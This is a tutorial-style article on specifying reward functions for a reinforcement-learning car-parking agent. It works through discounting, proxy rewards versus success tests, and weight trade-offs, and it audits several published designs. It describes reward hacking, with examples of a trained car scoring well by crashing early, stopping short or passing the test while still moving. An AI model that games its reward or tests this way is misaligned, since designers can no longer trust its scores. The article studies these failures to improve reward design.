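# Specifying a reward function for a reinforcement learning agent: the example of a car that must park

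## What a reward function is and what the car does with it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task by trial and error. After every action the program receives a number, called the reward, and training changes its behavior to maximize the total reward. The formula that produces the reward is the reward function. Usually a person has to write it by translating a goal expressed in words into arithmetic.

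Parking a car is a good example of turning a goal into a reward function, because the goal fits in one sentence but the designer must decide how to define nearly every word of it. Suppose a car in a simulated lot must stop between the lines of a bay without touching the curb. In simulation, the car can fail millions of times without damage, and what it learns can also work on a real car. In *ParkingWorld*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a parking program in a simulator built from scans of real parking sites, then ran it on an actual car, which parked successfully in 16 of 20 trials.

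### Once round the learning loop

The software that drives the car is the agent. In *Optimal Reward Shaping*, Özkaya and Gauger (2026) built a version of the task set in a flat square lot, 800 pixels on a side, with a curb line, a parked car at either end of the bay, and another car driving past.

The state is everything about the parking lot at one moment that affects what can happen next, such as the car's pose (its position and heading), its speed, and where the other cars are. In this design, the agent receives an observation of the state made up of 21 numbers. Nine of them give the car's position, heading, steering angle and speed, its offset from the center of the bay, and its distance from the curb line. The other twelve are distances to the nearest obstacle along rays spaced 30 degrees apart. An action combines driving forward, reversing or standing still with turning the wheel left,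 right or not at all, which gives nine possible actions. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, here using a neural network.

For each of the nine actions, the network estimates the total reward that would follow. The car usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, since otherwise it would never find out where the others lead. The simulator then moves the car for a fraction of a second, and the reward function turns the result into a number.

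The car then learns from the reward. Suppose the network had estimated the value of reversing to the left at 3, the step brought a reward of −1, and the best action in the new situation has an estimated value of 6. If a reward counts for nine tenths as much when it comes one step later, a better estimate would have been −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4. The training algorithm adjusts the network slightly so that its next estimate in a similar situation is closer to 4.4. Özkaya and Gauger ran this loop for ten million steps. Other algorithms adjust the probabilities of the actions directly, but the reward still determines which actions are better.

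### A five-step episode by hand

An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the car parks, hits something or runs out of time. The trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in that episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 1 the return is a plain sum of the rewards.

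A simple reward function for parking could give the car −1 for every step, +10 on the step in which it comes to rest between the lines, and −20 if a tire touches the curb, which also ends the episode.

| Step | What the car does | Reward | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drives forward past the bay | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | reverses, steering right | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 3 | reverses, steering left | −1 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
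| 4 | pulls forward to straighten | −1 | 0.729 | −0.729 |
| 5 | brakes between the lines | −1 + 10 = 9 | 0.6561 | 5.905 |
| | **Return** | **5** | | **2.47** |

If a tire had touched the curb at step 3, the rewards would have been −1, −1 and −21, and the undiscounted return would have been −23. Training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes that a policy would produce from the car's starting positions. A policy that parks as in the table in 90% of episodes and hits the curb at step 3 in the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 23 = 2.2.

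The discount factor, γ, is part of the task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, leaves its choice to the designer and illustrates it with a short corridor that has a reward at one end. At γ = 0, the agent has a reason to move toward the reward only when it is in the cell next to it. At γ = 1, every route that eventually reaches the reward is worth the same, including detours. At γ = 0.9, the shortest path is worth the most.

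Real parking episodes last far more than five steps, so γ can shrink the final reward to almost nothing. Özkaya and Gauger use γ = 0.99 and give the length of a step as 0.016 seconds in one place and 0.1 seconds in another. A ten-second maneuver takes 625 steps at the shorter length, and a reward on the last step is worth about 0.2% of its undiscounted value. At the longer length, the maneuver takes 100 steps and the reward keeps 37% of its value. The discount on the final reward therefore depends on both γ and the step duration, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists the omission of either as a warning sign in a published reward design.

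### Same intention, different task

The sentence "stop between the lines without touching the curb" does not appear in the loop. The distance to the curb is one of the 21 inputs, but only the −20 in the simple reward function penalizes touching it. If that penalty is removed and the sensors stay the same, training will favor driving over the curb wherever that saves a step.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) formally separates the reward function from the environment. It treats the environment as a decision process "without reward", which for the car means the lot, the physics, the nine actions, the starting positions and the discount factor. One can attach any reward function to this process, and that function determines how the possible policies rank.

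A small change to the reward function can reverse that order. The episode in the table takes five steps, and the car changes direction twice. In a six-step episode, the car drives forward for two steps, reverses into the space for three and brakes, so it changes direction only once. Without discounting, the simple reward function gives the five-step episode a return of 5 and the six-step episode a return of 4. With a penalty of 2 for every change of direction, the returns become 1 and 2, and the slower, smoother maneuver ranks higher. Both formulas are reasonable translations of the same sentence, which includes nothing about time or changes of direction.

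Published designs differ in just this way. Tao, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning in Constrained Parking Scenarios*, do charge for direction changes, and they pay a positive reward once the car reaches the target pose within a tolerance. If that reward is the same everywhere inside the tolerance, the small charge per step gives the car a reason to finish at the near edge of it. *Learning Reliable Parking Policies via Offline Reinforcement Learning with Quantized Action Representations* (2026) also pays only inside a tolerance, but multiplies the reward by

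$$e^{-(\alpha d_{\text{pos}} + \beta d_{\text{head}})}$$

where $d_{\text{pos}}$ and $d_{\text{head}}$ are the final errors in position and heading, and α and β set how much each error matters. With α at an illustrative 1 per meter, a perfectly straight car 30 centimeters off center earns 74% of the full amount. This car has a reason to keep adjusting, as long as the gain exceeds what the same formula charges for a longer and less smooth path.

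The reward hypothesis is the claim that any goal can be expressed as a sum of numbers. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". One practical difficulty is that most methods compute each reward from the current step alone, while some goals depend on what happened earlier. This is less of a problem for parking, since a simulator can register contact with the curb in the step where it happens.

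### Three things people call "the goal"

When someone says that a trained car "achieved its goal", "goal" can mean any of three things. The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the reward function used as a stand-in for the true objective. The success test is the condition in the code that must be met for the car to count as parked.

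*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) points out that the things people ultimately care about, such as a comfortable ride, typically can't be measured directly, so the designer has to reward something measurable instead. A policy can then score highly on this proxy reward while failing the true objective, which researchers call reward hacking.

The design by Özkaya and Gauger separates the training reward from the measure of good parking more clearly than most. During training, the car receives a reward at each step, with terms for time, distance, heading, position in the parking lane and changes of drive direction, plus a final bonus or penalty. A separate score from 0 to 100 grades the car's final pose. The score is 0 after a collision, and otherwise it is 100 times the product of three fractions, for closeness to the center of the bay, alignment with it, and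 staying inside the lane. An attempt counts as a success if the score exceeds a threshold. An outside search program then tries values for eleven constants in the reward and the success test, looking for those that give the highest average score over 1,000 test episodes. The step reward is thus a means of raising the score, which is closer to what the designers want.

Suppose the car stops 15 pixels too far forward and 3 degrees crooked, with all four corners inside the lane. The closeness fraction is 1 − 15/300 = 0.95, the alignment fraction is 1 − 3/90 ≈ 0.967, and the score is 91.8. The search program picks a threshold between 94 and 99.9, so this car does not count as parked. For a real car about 4.4 meters long, 15 pixels would be about 33 centimeters, and many drivers would accept that. A car that moves back and forth forty times and ends up perfectly centered still scores 100, because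 the score depends only on the final pose and on collisions.

Other designs merge two of the three, the proxy and the success test. In a widely used open-source parking environment, whose code appears in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.parking_env*, the reward at each step falls as the errors in position and heading grow. The success test applies a cutoff to the same formula. The proxy and the test can hardly disagree, but any mistake in the formula affects both.

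### Rewarding outcomes

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence gives the standard advice on writing the formula, which is to base the measure of performance on what one wants to achieve in the environment, not on how one thinks the agent should behave. Knox and colleagues shorten this to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". For the car, resting between the lines and not touching the curb are outcomes, while backing in is a method. A reward for backing in would favor it even where the bay is easier to enter forward.

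The Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a documentation page for the same open-source project, similarly favors keeping the reward function as simple as possible and letting good behavior emerge from learning. On this view, a driving agent does not need a reward for keeping its distance, because the car in front may brake at any time and keeping back is the best way to avoid hitting it. Likewise, a large enough penalty for touching the curb should make the car approach it carefully without a separate term for carefulness.

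Designers usually break the rule. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 rewarded ways of driving as well as results. One penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. They acknowledge that the classification involves judgment, because few of the publications specify which reward terms define the goal and which are hints.

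An agent receives a sparse reward only at the end of an episode and a dense reward at every step. Parking suits a sparse reward in principle, since most of what matters is how the attempt ends. But *Double Q-Learning for a Simple Parking Problem* (Klęsk, 2025) describes a car that starts ten meters from the bay, moves at random and receives only −0.1 for each tenth of a second until it is accurately placed, correctly angled and fully stopped. This practically never happens by chance, and because the penalty is the same at every step, the car has nothing to learn from. Klęsk calls success under such a reward a "needle in a haystack" and adds penalties for distance and angle, so that the reward changes as the car gets nearer.

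Extra reward like this, added to guide learning rather than to define the goal, is called shaping. The hint can become part of the task. If the car is penalized for its straight-line distance from the bay, the first move in the table above, driving forward past the bay, increases the penalty, even though it sets up the whole maneuver. Shi and Knox say such terms leak the designer's idea of how to do the task into the reward.

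Help with learning can also come from outside the reward. Tao and colleagues chose what they call a sparse reward because badly defined dense ones often lead to unintended behavior. To make it learnable, they started the car close to its target pose and moved the start further away as training went on. Their final system parked in 92.2% of cases on a benchmark of tight spaces, against 47.1% for Hybrid A*, a standard path planner. Even so, their reward includes small penalties for idling, for changing direction and for each step. The idling penalty is surely a hint about method, but the penalty for changing direction is harder to classify, since passengers may well care about it. That penalty alone did not keep direction changes rare. An earlier version of the system that included it still averaged 53.4 turning points per path. The average fell to 4.3 once the researchers had the policy choose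 actions in chunks instead of one at a time.

All of this also applies to methods that don't learn. Hybrid A* searches for a low-cost path, and someone has to write the cost formula. If the formula includes the length of the path but leaves out the curb, the planner will return a short path across the curb. Knox and colleagues treat designing a cost function and designing a reward function as the same problem with the sign reversed. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, write that the shortcomings they found in driving rewards also apply to the objective functions of conventional driving software, which handles perception, planning and control in separate modules.

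## Deciding what counts as parked

The instruction "Stop between the lines without touching the curb" sets two conditions, but most drivers would expect more of a parked car. It should be straight and stationary, leave room for the doors of neighboring cars to open, and be in a bay where it may legally park. Before rewarding any of this, a designer must express each expectation as a quantity that a simulator can compute.

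### From objectives to measurements

Shi and Knox offer a procedure for this, inspired by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. The designer lists every objective, asks why each one matters, and asks the same of the answers until a set of fundamental objectives covers everything on the list. In their driving example, people want to avoid traffic and construction because both cause delays, so the fundamental objective is a short trip. The designer then looks for outcome variables, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the fundamental objectives. A short trip can be measured by its duration in seconds. For avoiding collisions, they suggest peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Weights come later in their method, from people's preferences between episodes.

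Acceleration is an imperfect measure of collisions. It barely changes when a tire brushes the curb at walking pace, but it peaks when a driver brakes hard for a child, even if the car hits nothing. In a simulator, it is better to detect contact directly, since the program has the outline of every object.

Applied to parking, the procedure gives something like this:

| Objective | Why it matters | Possible measurement | What the measurement misses |
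|---|---|---|---|
| All corners inside the lines | Other drivers need their bays and the aisle | How far each corner lies beyond the nearest line | Mirrors; a neighbor who has parked over the line |
| Straight in the bay | A crooked car takes up door room and is harder to drive out | Angle between the car and the bay | Front wheels that are still turned |
| Standing still | People are about to get out | Speed, over at least a second | A car that would roll away on a slope |
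| No contact with the curb | Tires suffer, and people walk on the other side | Whether the outline of a tire crosses the curb line | How hard the contact was; a bumper hanging over the sidewalk |
| Little time | Passengers wait, and so do drivers in the aisle | Seconds from start to standstill | How many people are waiting |
| Passenger comfort | Jolts are unpleasant | Peak acceleration, jerk, changes of direction | Alarm at passing a wall with 5 centimeters to spare |
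| Room for the neighbors' doors | People have to get into their cars | Gap between the sides of the two cars | A neighbor who arrives later or needs a wheelchair ramp |
| A bay the car may use | Fines; some drivers depend on reserved bays | Category of the bay on the simulator's map | Temporary signs; a time limit that runs out later |

Drivers stay inside the lines, park straight and leave room for doors to give other people the space they need. The painted lines are usually a good guide to that space. But if the driver on the left has parked over the line, a considerate person moves over to the right, and a reward based only on the lines would penalize this.

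A car's speed is zero for an instant when it changes from forward to reverse, so a test that checks only a single step can count the car as parked in the middle of the maneuver. When an agent can game one measurement, Shi and Knox suggest using several at once, chosen so that the agent can satisfy them all only by doing roughly what the designer wants. Here, that could mean requiring the car to hold both the right pose and zero speed for a full second.

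They also discuss outcomes that nobody can observe during training, such as passenger satisfaction, since no passenger can comment on millions of simulated steps. They recommend measuring a cause of the outcome instead. For comfort, this again means measuring acceleration and jerk, which don't capture the passenger's alarm at the nearby wall.

Geometry alone can't determine whether a car is parked legally, because a bay reserved for disabled drivers can have the same dimensions as the one next to it. Designers tend to avoid the problem by giving the car its target. In ParkingWorld, for example, Yu and colleagues have a person select the bay, so the policy doesn't need information about whether the car may use it.

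### What the law and the industry require

Written definitions of good parking already exist for human drivers. Section 22502 of California's Vehicle Code requires a car parked along an ordinary two-way street to be parallel to the curb, with its right-hand wheels within 18 inches (46 centimeters) of it. The phrase "without touching the curb" sets no maximum distance. A reward that penalizes contact but ignores distance therefore encourages the car to stop well clear of the curb, possibly farther away than the law allows.

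The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has two standards for cars that help with parking. Standard 16787 (ISO, 2017) covers systems that steer while the driver controls the speed. It requires the car to finish within a set tolerance of its target position and gives the size of the test spaces. A perpendicular test space between two parked cars is 1.2 meters wider than the car, which leaves 60 centimeters on each side if the car is centered. A parallel test space for a car between 4 and 6 meters long is a quarter longer than the car.

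Standard 20900 covers systems that also accelerate and brake. A draft of its second edition (ISO, 2022) requires such a system to stop the car within certain tolerances. The system's job includes applying the parking brake, and it may operate only at speeds up to 10 kilometers per hour.

*Mirroring the Parking Target* (2024), which presents a path planner for automated parking, bases its definition of success on these two standards. The car must park in less than 180 seconds without a collision, and end up within 3 degrees of straight with its whole outline inside the space. When it reverses into a bay, it also needs margins of more than 10 centimeters. The heading limit is fairly tight, because at 3 degrees each end of a 5-meter car is only 13 centimeters out of line with the middle. The criteria include no condition on speed, although standard 20900 requires the car to stop.

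### Success tests in published designs

Tests written for reinforcement learning are mostly looser. *Train PPO Agent for Automatic Parking Valet*, a worked example from MathWorks for its engineering software MATLAB, counts the car as parked when its position is within 0.75 meters of the target and its heading is within 10 degrees. The agent chooses only the steering angle, and the car moves at a constant 2 meters per second, so it cannot stop. The episode ends once the car is within both tolerances.

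In ISO's perpendicular test space, a car 0.75 meters off to one side would overlap the neighboring car by 15 centimeters. The MathWorks example ends the episode with a penalty if the car hits an obstacle, so in a space that narrow the collision check would rule out a position that the success test allows. If the bays on both sides were empty, a car in that position could count as parked.

*Learning Reliable Parking Policies via Offline Reinforcement Learning with Quantized Action Representations* allows errors of up to 1.2 meters in position and 15 degrees in heading. In one bay that the policy had not seen in training, it succeeded in 97% of episodes, with average errors of 0.95 meters and 9.5 degrees. A car with those errors would fail the MathWorks test on position and the ISO-based criteria on heading. A success rate therefore means little unless the criteria for success are known, and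 comparing rates between papers is risky even when the task sounds the same.

Yu and colleagues measure overlap instead of distance. Their score is the area that the car and the bay share, divided by the smaller of their two areas. The car has arrived when the score exceeds 0.9 and the heading error is below 75 degrees. They call the score IoU, for "intersection over union", but the usual IoU divides by the total area the two cover. For a car of 2 by 5 meters in a bay of 2.5 by 5.5 meters, the usual IoU could never exceed 10/13.75 = 0.73, so even a perfectly parked car would miss the 0.9 threshold. Dividing by the smaller area gives the car a score of 1 anywhere inside the lines.

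The paper gives the 75-degree limit twice, so it is probably not a misprint. The limit is less lax than it seems because the overlap condition also restricts the heading. In the same bay, a centered car has a tenth of its area outside the lines once it is about 21 degrees crooked. This is still poor parking, with two corners more than half a meter over the lines. The 75-degree limit seems mainly to exclude a car that faces the wrong way.

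This test has no speed condition either. The reward even includes a small penalty whenever the car moves less than a centimeter between two steps, to keep it from getting stuck. This penalty does no harm at the target as long as arrival ends the episode. But if a designer changed the test to require the car to stand still for a second, they would also have to switch off the penalty at the target, because otherwise the reward would penalize the car for stopping as required.

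For a car that has not hit anything, Özkaya and Gauger's 100-point score for the final pose is

$$S = 100 \times \left(1-\frac{d}{300}\right) \times \left(1-\frac{|\Delta\theta|}{90^\circ}\right) \times \left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{100}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance in pixels from the center of the car to the center of the bay, $\Delta\theta$ is the heading error, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the corners stick out sideways beyond the parking lane, less a margin of 5 pixels on each side. A factor that would be negative counts as 0. Because the three factors multiply, a car at right angles to the bay scores 0 even if it is perfectly centered. Near the top of the scale, though, the product behaves almost like a sum, and the car can trade one error for another. A straight car 18 pixels off center scores 94, and so does one that is 9 pixels off and 2.7 degrees crooked.

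The lowest and highest success thresholds that the designers allow, 94 and 99.9, define very different tasks. If the simulated car again stands for a real one of 4.4 meters, a straight car can be 40 centimeters off center at a threshold of 94, but less than 7 millimeters, or 0.3 pixels, at 99.9. The car moves at 100 pixels per second or not at all, so even at the shorter of the paper's two step lengths it covers 1.6 pixels per step and can easily jump over the target zone. $S$ does not depend on speed, so a car that lands in the zone passes even if it is still moving.

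The position of the target also matters, because a car parked exactly on it is too far from the curb for California's rule. The curb line is 80 pixels from the center of the bay, and the car is 100 pixels wide, so a car with a perfect score is 30 pixels from the curb, or 66 centimeters at the same scale. Moving close enough to satisfy the rule would lower its score by at least 3 points, and it would then fail any threshold above 97.

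To see how the tests differ, suppose a 5 by 2 meter car is in an 8 by 4 meter bay. The car is 60 centimeters to one side of the bay's center, 8 degrees crooked and still rolling at 2 meters per second.

| Test | Position | Heading | Speed | Does this car pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mirroring the Parking Target* | Whole outline inside the space | Within 3° | No condition | No, too crooked |
| MathWorks | Within 0.75 m | Within 10° | Always 2 m/s | Yes |
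| *Learning Reliable Parking Policies via Offline Reinforcement Learning with Quantized Action Representations* | Within 1.2 m | Within 15° | No condition | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | Overlap above 0.9 | Within 75° | No condition | Yes |
| Özkaya and Gauger | Part of $S$ | Part of $S$ | No condition | No, $S$ is at most 83 |

None of the five would reject the car for moving.

### An audit of highway-env

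The open-source parking environment in which the reward and the success test share one formula belongs to a simulator called highway-env. The Farama Foundation's code compares the car with its target on six features: two coordinates, two velocities, and the cosine and sine of the heading. It multiplies each difference by a weight, adds up the results and takes the square root. With the default settings, this gives

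$$D = \sqrt{\frac{|\Delta x|}{100} + 0.3\,\frac{|\Delta y|}{100} + 0\cdot\frac{|\Delta v_x|}{5} + 0\cdot\frac{|\Delta v_y|}{5} + 0.02\,|\Delta\cos\theta| + 0.02\,|\Delta\sin\theta|}$$

The reward at each step is $-D$, with a further −5 for a collision. The car counts as parked when $D$ is below 0.12.

The divisors are easy to overlook. The parking code lists them next to the weights, but the Farama Foundation's code applies them in a separate file for observations, to the features of both the car and the target. This divides positions in meters by 100 before the weights apply.

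A cutoff of 0.12 is looser than it looks because it applies to the square root of the weighted error. The weighted error itself has to stay below 0.12² = 0.0144. If there is no other error, the car can be 1.44 meters off in the $x$ direction, because 1.44/100 = 0.0144. In the $y$ direction it can be 4.8 meters off, because 0.3 × 4.8/100 is also 0.0144. The bays are 4 meters wide and 8 meters long and run along $y$, so the larger tolerance applies along the bay. The Farama Foundation's *Kinematics* page gives the size of the car as 5 by 2 meters. A centered car therefore has 1 meter to spare on each side and 1.5 meters at each end, which is less than the tolerance in both directions.

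| Pose of the car | Weighted error | $D$ | Counts as parked? | What a person would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered, nose in, at rest | 0 | 0 | Yes | A parked car |
| 1.2 m to one side | 0.0120 | 0.110 | Yes | 20 cm of the car over the line |
| Centered, 30° crooked | 0.0127 | 0.113 | Yes | Two corners 12 cm over the lines |
| 4.5 m short of the center | 0.0135 | 0.116 | Yes | 3 of the car's 5 meters in the aisle |
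| The same, driving at 5 m/s | 0.0135 | 0.116 | Yes | A car on its way into the bay |
| 1 m to one side and 1.5 m short | 0.0145 | 0.1204 | No | A car just inside the lines |
| Centered, backed in, at rest | 0.0400 | 0.200 | No | A parked car |

Fewer than half of the positions in which a straight, nose-in car passes put it entirely inside the lines. The car from the previous comparison, 60 centimeters off and 8 degrees crooked, has a $D$ of 0.095 and passes comfortably.

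In practice the result is worse than the range of tolerances suggests, because the episode ends at the first step on which the car passes. A car that drives straight in along the middle of the bay passes once its center is within 4.8 meters of the target, when only the first 1.7 meters of the car are inside the bay. If it is going 10 meters per second at that point and brakes at 5 meters per second squared, it needs 10 meters to stop, so it would hit the wall behind the bay, which is 8.8 meters from its nose. The simulator doesn't reach the crash because it has already recorded a success and ended the episode.

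The last row of the table has the opposite problem. The target heading points into the bay, so a car that has reversed in is 180 degrees off, which alone adds 0.04 to the weighted error. Even in the exact center of the bay, the car would lose 0.2 points at every step until time ran out. Some parking lots require drivers to park nose in, but the designer's original sentence didn't include that requirement.

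Lowering the cutoff to 0.067 would reduce the tolerance along the bay to 1.5 meters, and every car that passed would be inside the lines. But a single cutoff scales all the tolerances together, so the test would also reject straight cars more than 45 centimeters off center, although the bay leaves them a meter on each side. Separate limits for each direction would avoid this. However low the cutoff, the test would still not require the car to stop.

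### Attributes left out and attributes counted twice

If the reward formula has no term for an attribute, the attribute doesn't vary at random but takes whatever value increases the rest of the reward. In highway-env, the car receives a reward of -0.12 or lower at every step before success, and it makes five decisions per second. If braking gently delays its arrival by two seconds, it loses at least 1.2 points and gains nothing, so training favors arriving fast.

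Leaving speed out of the reward matters only because success ends the episode. If the episode continued to its limit of 100 seconds, a car that drove through the target would lose points on every later step, so the best policy would be to stop there, even with no term for speed. Whether an attribute is missing depends on the rules for ending an episode as well as on the reward formula.

Adding a speed condition to the success test alone is better than giving speed a positive weight in the formula, which also sets the reward at every step and would therefore penalize the car for driving across the lot. For example, the test could require the car to stay below 0.1 meters per second for one second. The existing reward already gives the car a reason to remain near the target for that long.

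Other omissions are harder to notice because the simulator never produces situations where they would matter. By default, highway-env contains no other cars, so a car that stops 44 centimeters over the line is in nobody's way. The environment also has no curb. A policy trained there could do well on every measure the simulator offers and still cause problems in a full parking lot, because none of those measures covers the room left for a neighbor's door or the distance to the curb.

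The reverse mistake is to count one thing twice. To find such redundancy, Shi and Knox draw the candidate variables as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it influences. A variable is covered if the reward includes it, or if it has incoming arrows and they all come from covered variables. They then look for the least burdensome set of reward terms that covers everything the designer cares about.

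The position of a car's center and the car's heading determine where its corners are, so a reward with terms for both already covers the clearance between the corners and the lines. Suppose the designer also adds a clearance term, and the reward deducts 1 point per degree of heading error and 1 point per 10 centimeters of lost clearance. When a centered car of 5 by 2 meters turns by 10 degrees, its outermost corners move 42 centimeters closer to the lines. The designer may think the penalty for a 10-degree error is 10 points, but it is now about 14.

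There is still a reason to keep the clearance term. If the reward only has penalties proportional to offset and heading error, the total penalty rises steadily as the car drifts sideways, with no jump at the painted line. For the neighbor, the line is roughly where the trouble starts. Özkaya and Gauger's score has a similar overlap. A straight car that stops 40 pixels too far forward scores 87, while one that stops 40 pixels too far toward the road scores 74, because it loses points for distance and again for leaving the lane. The lower score seems right, since the second car is sticking out into traffic.

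## Setting the weights and checking them on paper

One car takes a minute to park and leaves the curb alone. Another parks in twenty seconds and scrapes a tire. Measuring time and scrapes doesn't settle which of them should get the higher return. For that, the designer has to combine the measurements into one number, usually by multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results:

$$G = w_{\text{park}}\,n_{\text{park}} + w_{\text{scrape}}\,n_{\text{scrape}} + w_{\text{time}}\,t$$

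Here $n_{\text{park}}$ is 1 if the car parks and 0 if it doesn't, $n_{\text{scrape}}$ is the number of scrapes, and $t$ is the time in seconds.

Shi and Knox also use a sum of this kind, partly because of an argument Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made in 2000. A sum keeps the computation manageable, and the designer can build any nonlinearity into the measurements. For example, if stopping 20 centimeters off center is four times as bad as stopping 10 centimeters off, the formula can include the square of the offset. A sum is also easy to read, and a designer can work out many of its consequences with a calculator before training.

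### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose the weights are +10 for parking, −50 for a scrape and −0.1 for each second. A scrape then subtracts as much reward as 500 seconds of maneuvering, or a little over eight minutes. The reward for parking offsets 100 seconds of maneuvering, so a car that needs two minutes to get into a tight bay would score higher by giving up at once, if giving up carried no penalty.

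Multiplying all three weights by ten leaves both of these exchange rates and the ranking of possible policies unchanged. Because only the ratios between the weights matter, Shi and Knox count one fewer free choice than there are weights.

The exchange rates are easy to change by accident. At ten steps per second, −0.1 per second means −0.01 per step. If someone later halves the length of the step but keeps the −0.01, the time penalty per second doubles, and a scrape carries the same penalty as only 250 seconds. Some training algorithms also clip rewards, cutting off any value outside a fixed range. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list this among the traps, with the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. If the algorithm clips at −1 and +1, the penalty for the collision is no larger than the reward for arriving.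 Under the parking weights above, the same clipping would reduce the penalty for a scrape from the equivalent of 500 seconds to 10.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms share a unit and need no separate weights. If repairing a scuffed wheel costs $150 and a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour (both figures are only illustrations), a scrape is as bad as seven and a half hours of maneuvering, 54 times as much as under the weights above. Risks to life can be priced too. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone is worth $11.60, which would justify 35 minutes of extra care at $20 an hour.

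Some weights are hard to set even in money. Knox and colleagues point out that the penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, time lost in court and sometimes prison, with no obvious conversion between them. The gains and losses also fall to different people. A hasty maneuver saves the passenger seconds, while the owner pays for a damaged wheel and a pedestrian bears the risk of injury.

A weighted sum can be the wrong form for a reward. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward for the share of the route that a car has covered. A ride service that always drops its passengers halfway makes the same average progress as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. The parking equivalent of the first service is a car that always stops halfway into the bay and blocks the aisle. If no amount of time saved should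 justify a scrape, a designer may prefer a hard limit to a weight.

### The break-even probability

The weights also determine how much risk is worth taking. A car facing a narrow bay can try to park or stay where it is. If $p$ is its chance of parking cleanly and the only other result of trying is a scrape, the two choices have equal expected returns when

$$p\,G_{\text{park}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{scrape}} = G_{\text{stay}}$$

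Solving for $p$ gives the break-even probability:

$$p^* = \frac{G_{\text{stay}} - G_{\text{scrape}}}{G_{\text{park}} - G_{\text{scrape}}}$$

If we ignore the time penalty and assume that a scrape ends the attempt, then with rewards of +10 for parking, −50 for a scrape and 0 for staying out, the break-even probability of success, $p^*$, is 50/60, or five sixths. The car should try to park whenever it expects fewer than one scrape in six attempts.

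A penalty for scraping that is five times the reward for parking can still be too small. A car that parks nine times out of ten and scrapes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Staying out returns 0, so training favors the attempt, even though most owners would probably tell such a car to stay out. Knox uses the same three returns for a whole drive, where the bad outcome is a crash and the mismatch with what people want is harder to dismiss.

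It is more useful to work backward from an acceptable scrape rate to the penalty. If the designer would accept one scrape in 100 attempts, the penalty has to be 99 times the prize, or 990. For one in 1,000, it has to be 9,990. People seem to find it much easier to say how many scrapes they would tolerate than how many points a scrape deserves.

The return for staying out matters just as much, and designers tend to forget it. With the time penalty restored at 0.1 points per second, a clean attempt that takes 40 seconds returns 6, a scrape after 20 seconds returns −52, and staying out until the 100-second time limit returns −10. The break-even probability of a clean attempt falls to 42/58, or about 72%, so the car should now try even when the chance of a scrape is as high as 28%. The designer may have added the time penalty only to discourage dawdling, but it also makes the car accept a higher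 risk of scraping.

The break-even probability is the risk of a scrape at which trying to park stops being worthwhile, not a prediction of how often the trained car will scrape. The car can scrape far less often than that if driving carefully loses it few points. Suppose that creeping over the last meter takes 5 extra seconds and lowers the risk of a scrape from 10% to 1%. The extra time subtracts 0.5 points from the expected reward and the lower risk adds about 5, so creeping is better even under the lax weights. The lax weights cause trouble in bays where the car can't park safely however slowly it creeps.

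### Crashing or waiting in highway-env

The same arithmetic shows a problem in highway-env, the simulator from the previous section. Its parking reward is negative at every step, and a crash subtracts 5 points once and ends the episode.

A car that is 20 meters from its bay along the $x$ axis, with no other error, has a weighted error of 20/100 = 0.2. The square root of that is 0.447, so the car loses 0.447 points per step. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.abstract*, which the simulator's environments share, adds a fifth of a second to the clock at each decision, so a full 100-second episode lasts 500 steps. If the car waits there for the whole episode, it loses about 224 points, compared with 5.4 if it crashes at once.

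Here are five things the car could do, counting only the distance along $x$ and ignoring the turn into the bay:

| Behavior | Return, no discount | Return at γ = 0.95 | Return with 1 added per step, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the bay at 2.5 m/s and counts as parked at step 38 | −11.6 | −6.1 | 26.4 |
| Drives up at the same speed but stops 1.5 m from the center and stays there | −68.2 | −6.4 | 431.8 |
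| Waits 20 m away for 500 steps | −223.6 | −8.9 | 276.4 |
| Crashes at once | −5.4 | −5.4 | −4.4 |
| Drives into a wall at step 14 | −11.3 | −7.1 | 2.7 |

Without discounting, an immediate crash has a higher return than a clean parking maneuver. But the car can't crash immediately, because it starts in the middle of the lot, at least 18 meters of driving from the nearest wall. At an acceleration of 5 meters per second squared, it hits that wall on the 14th step. The last row accounts for this delay, with the distance to the bay held constant during the drive. The crash still has a slightly higher return than the slow, clean maneuver.

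A policy that drives well still scores better by parking, because driving to the bay at 5 meters per second loses only 5.7 points, far fewer than driving into the wall. But early in training, the policy hasn't yet found the bay. In practice it can either wander about or hit something, and hitting something loses far fewer points.

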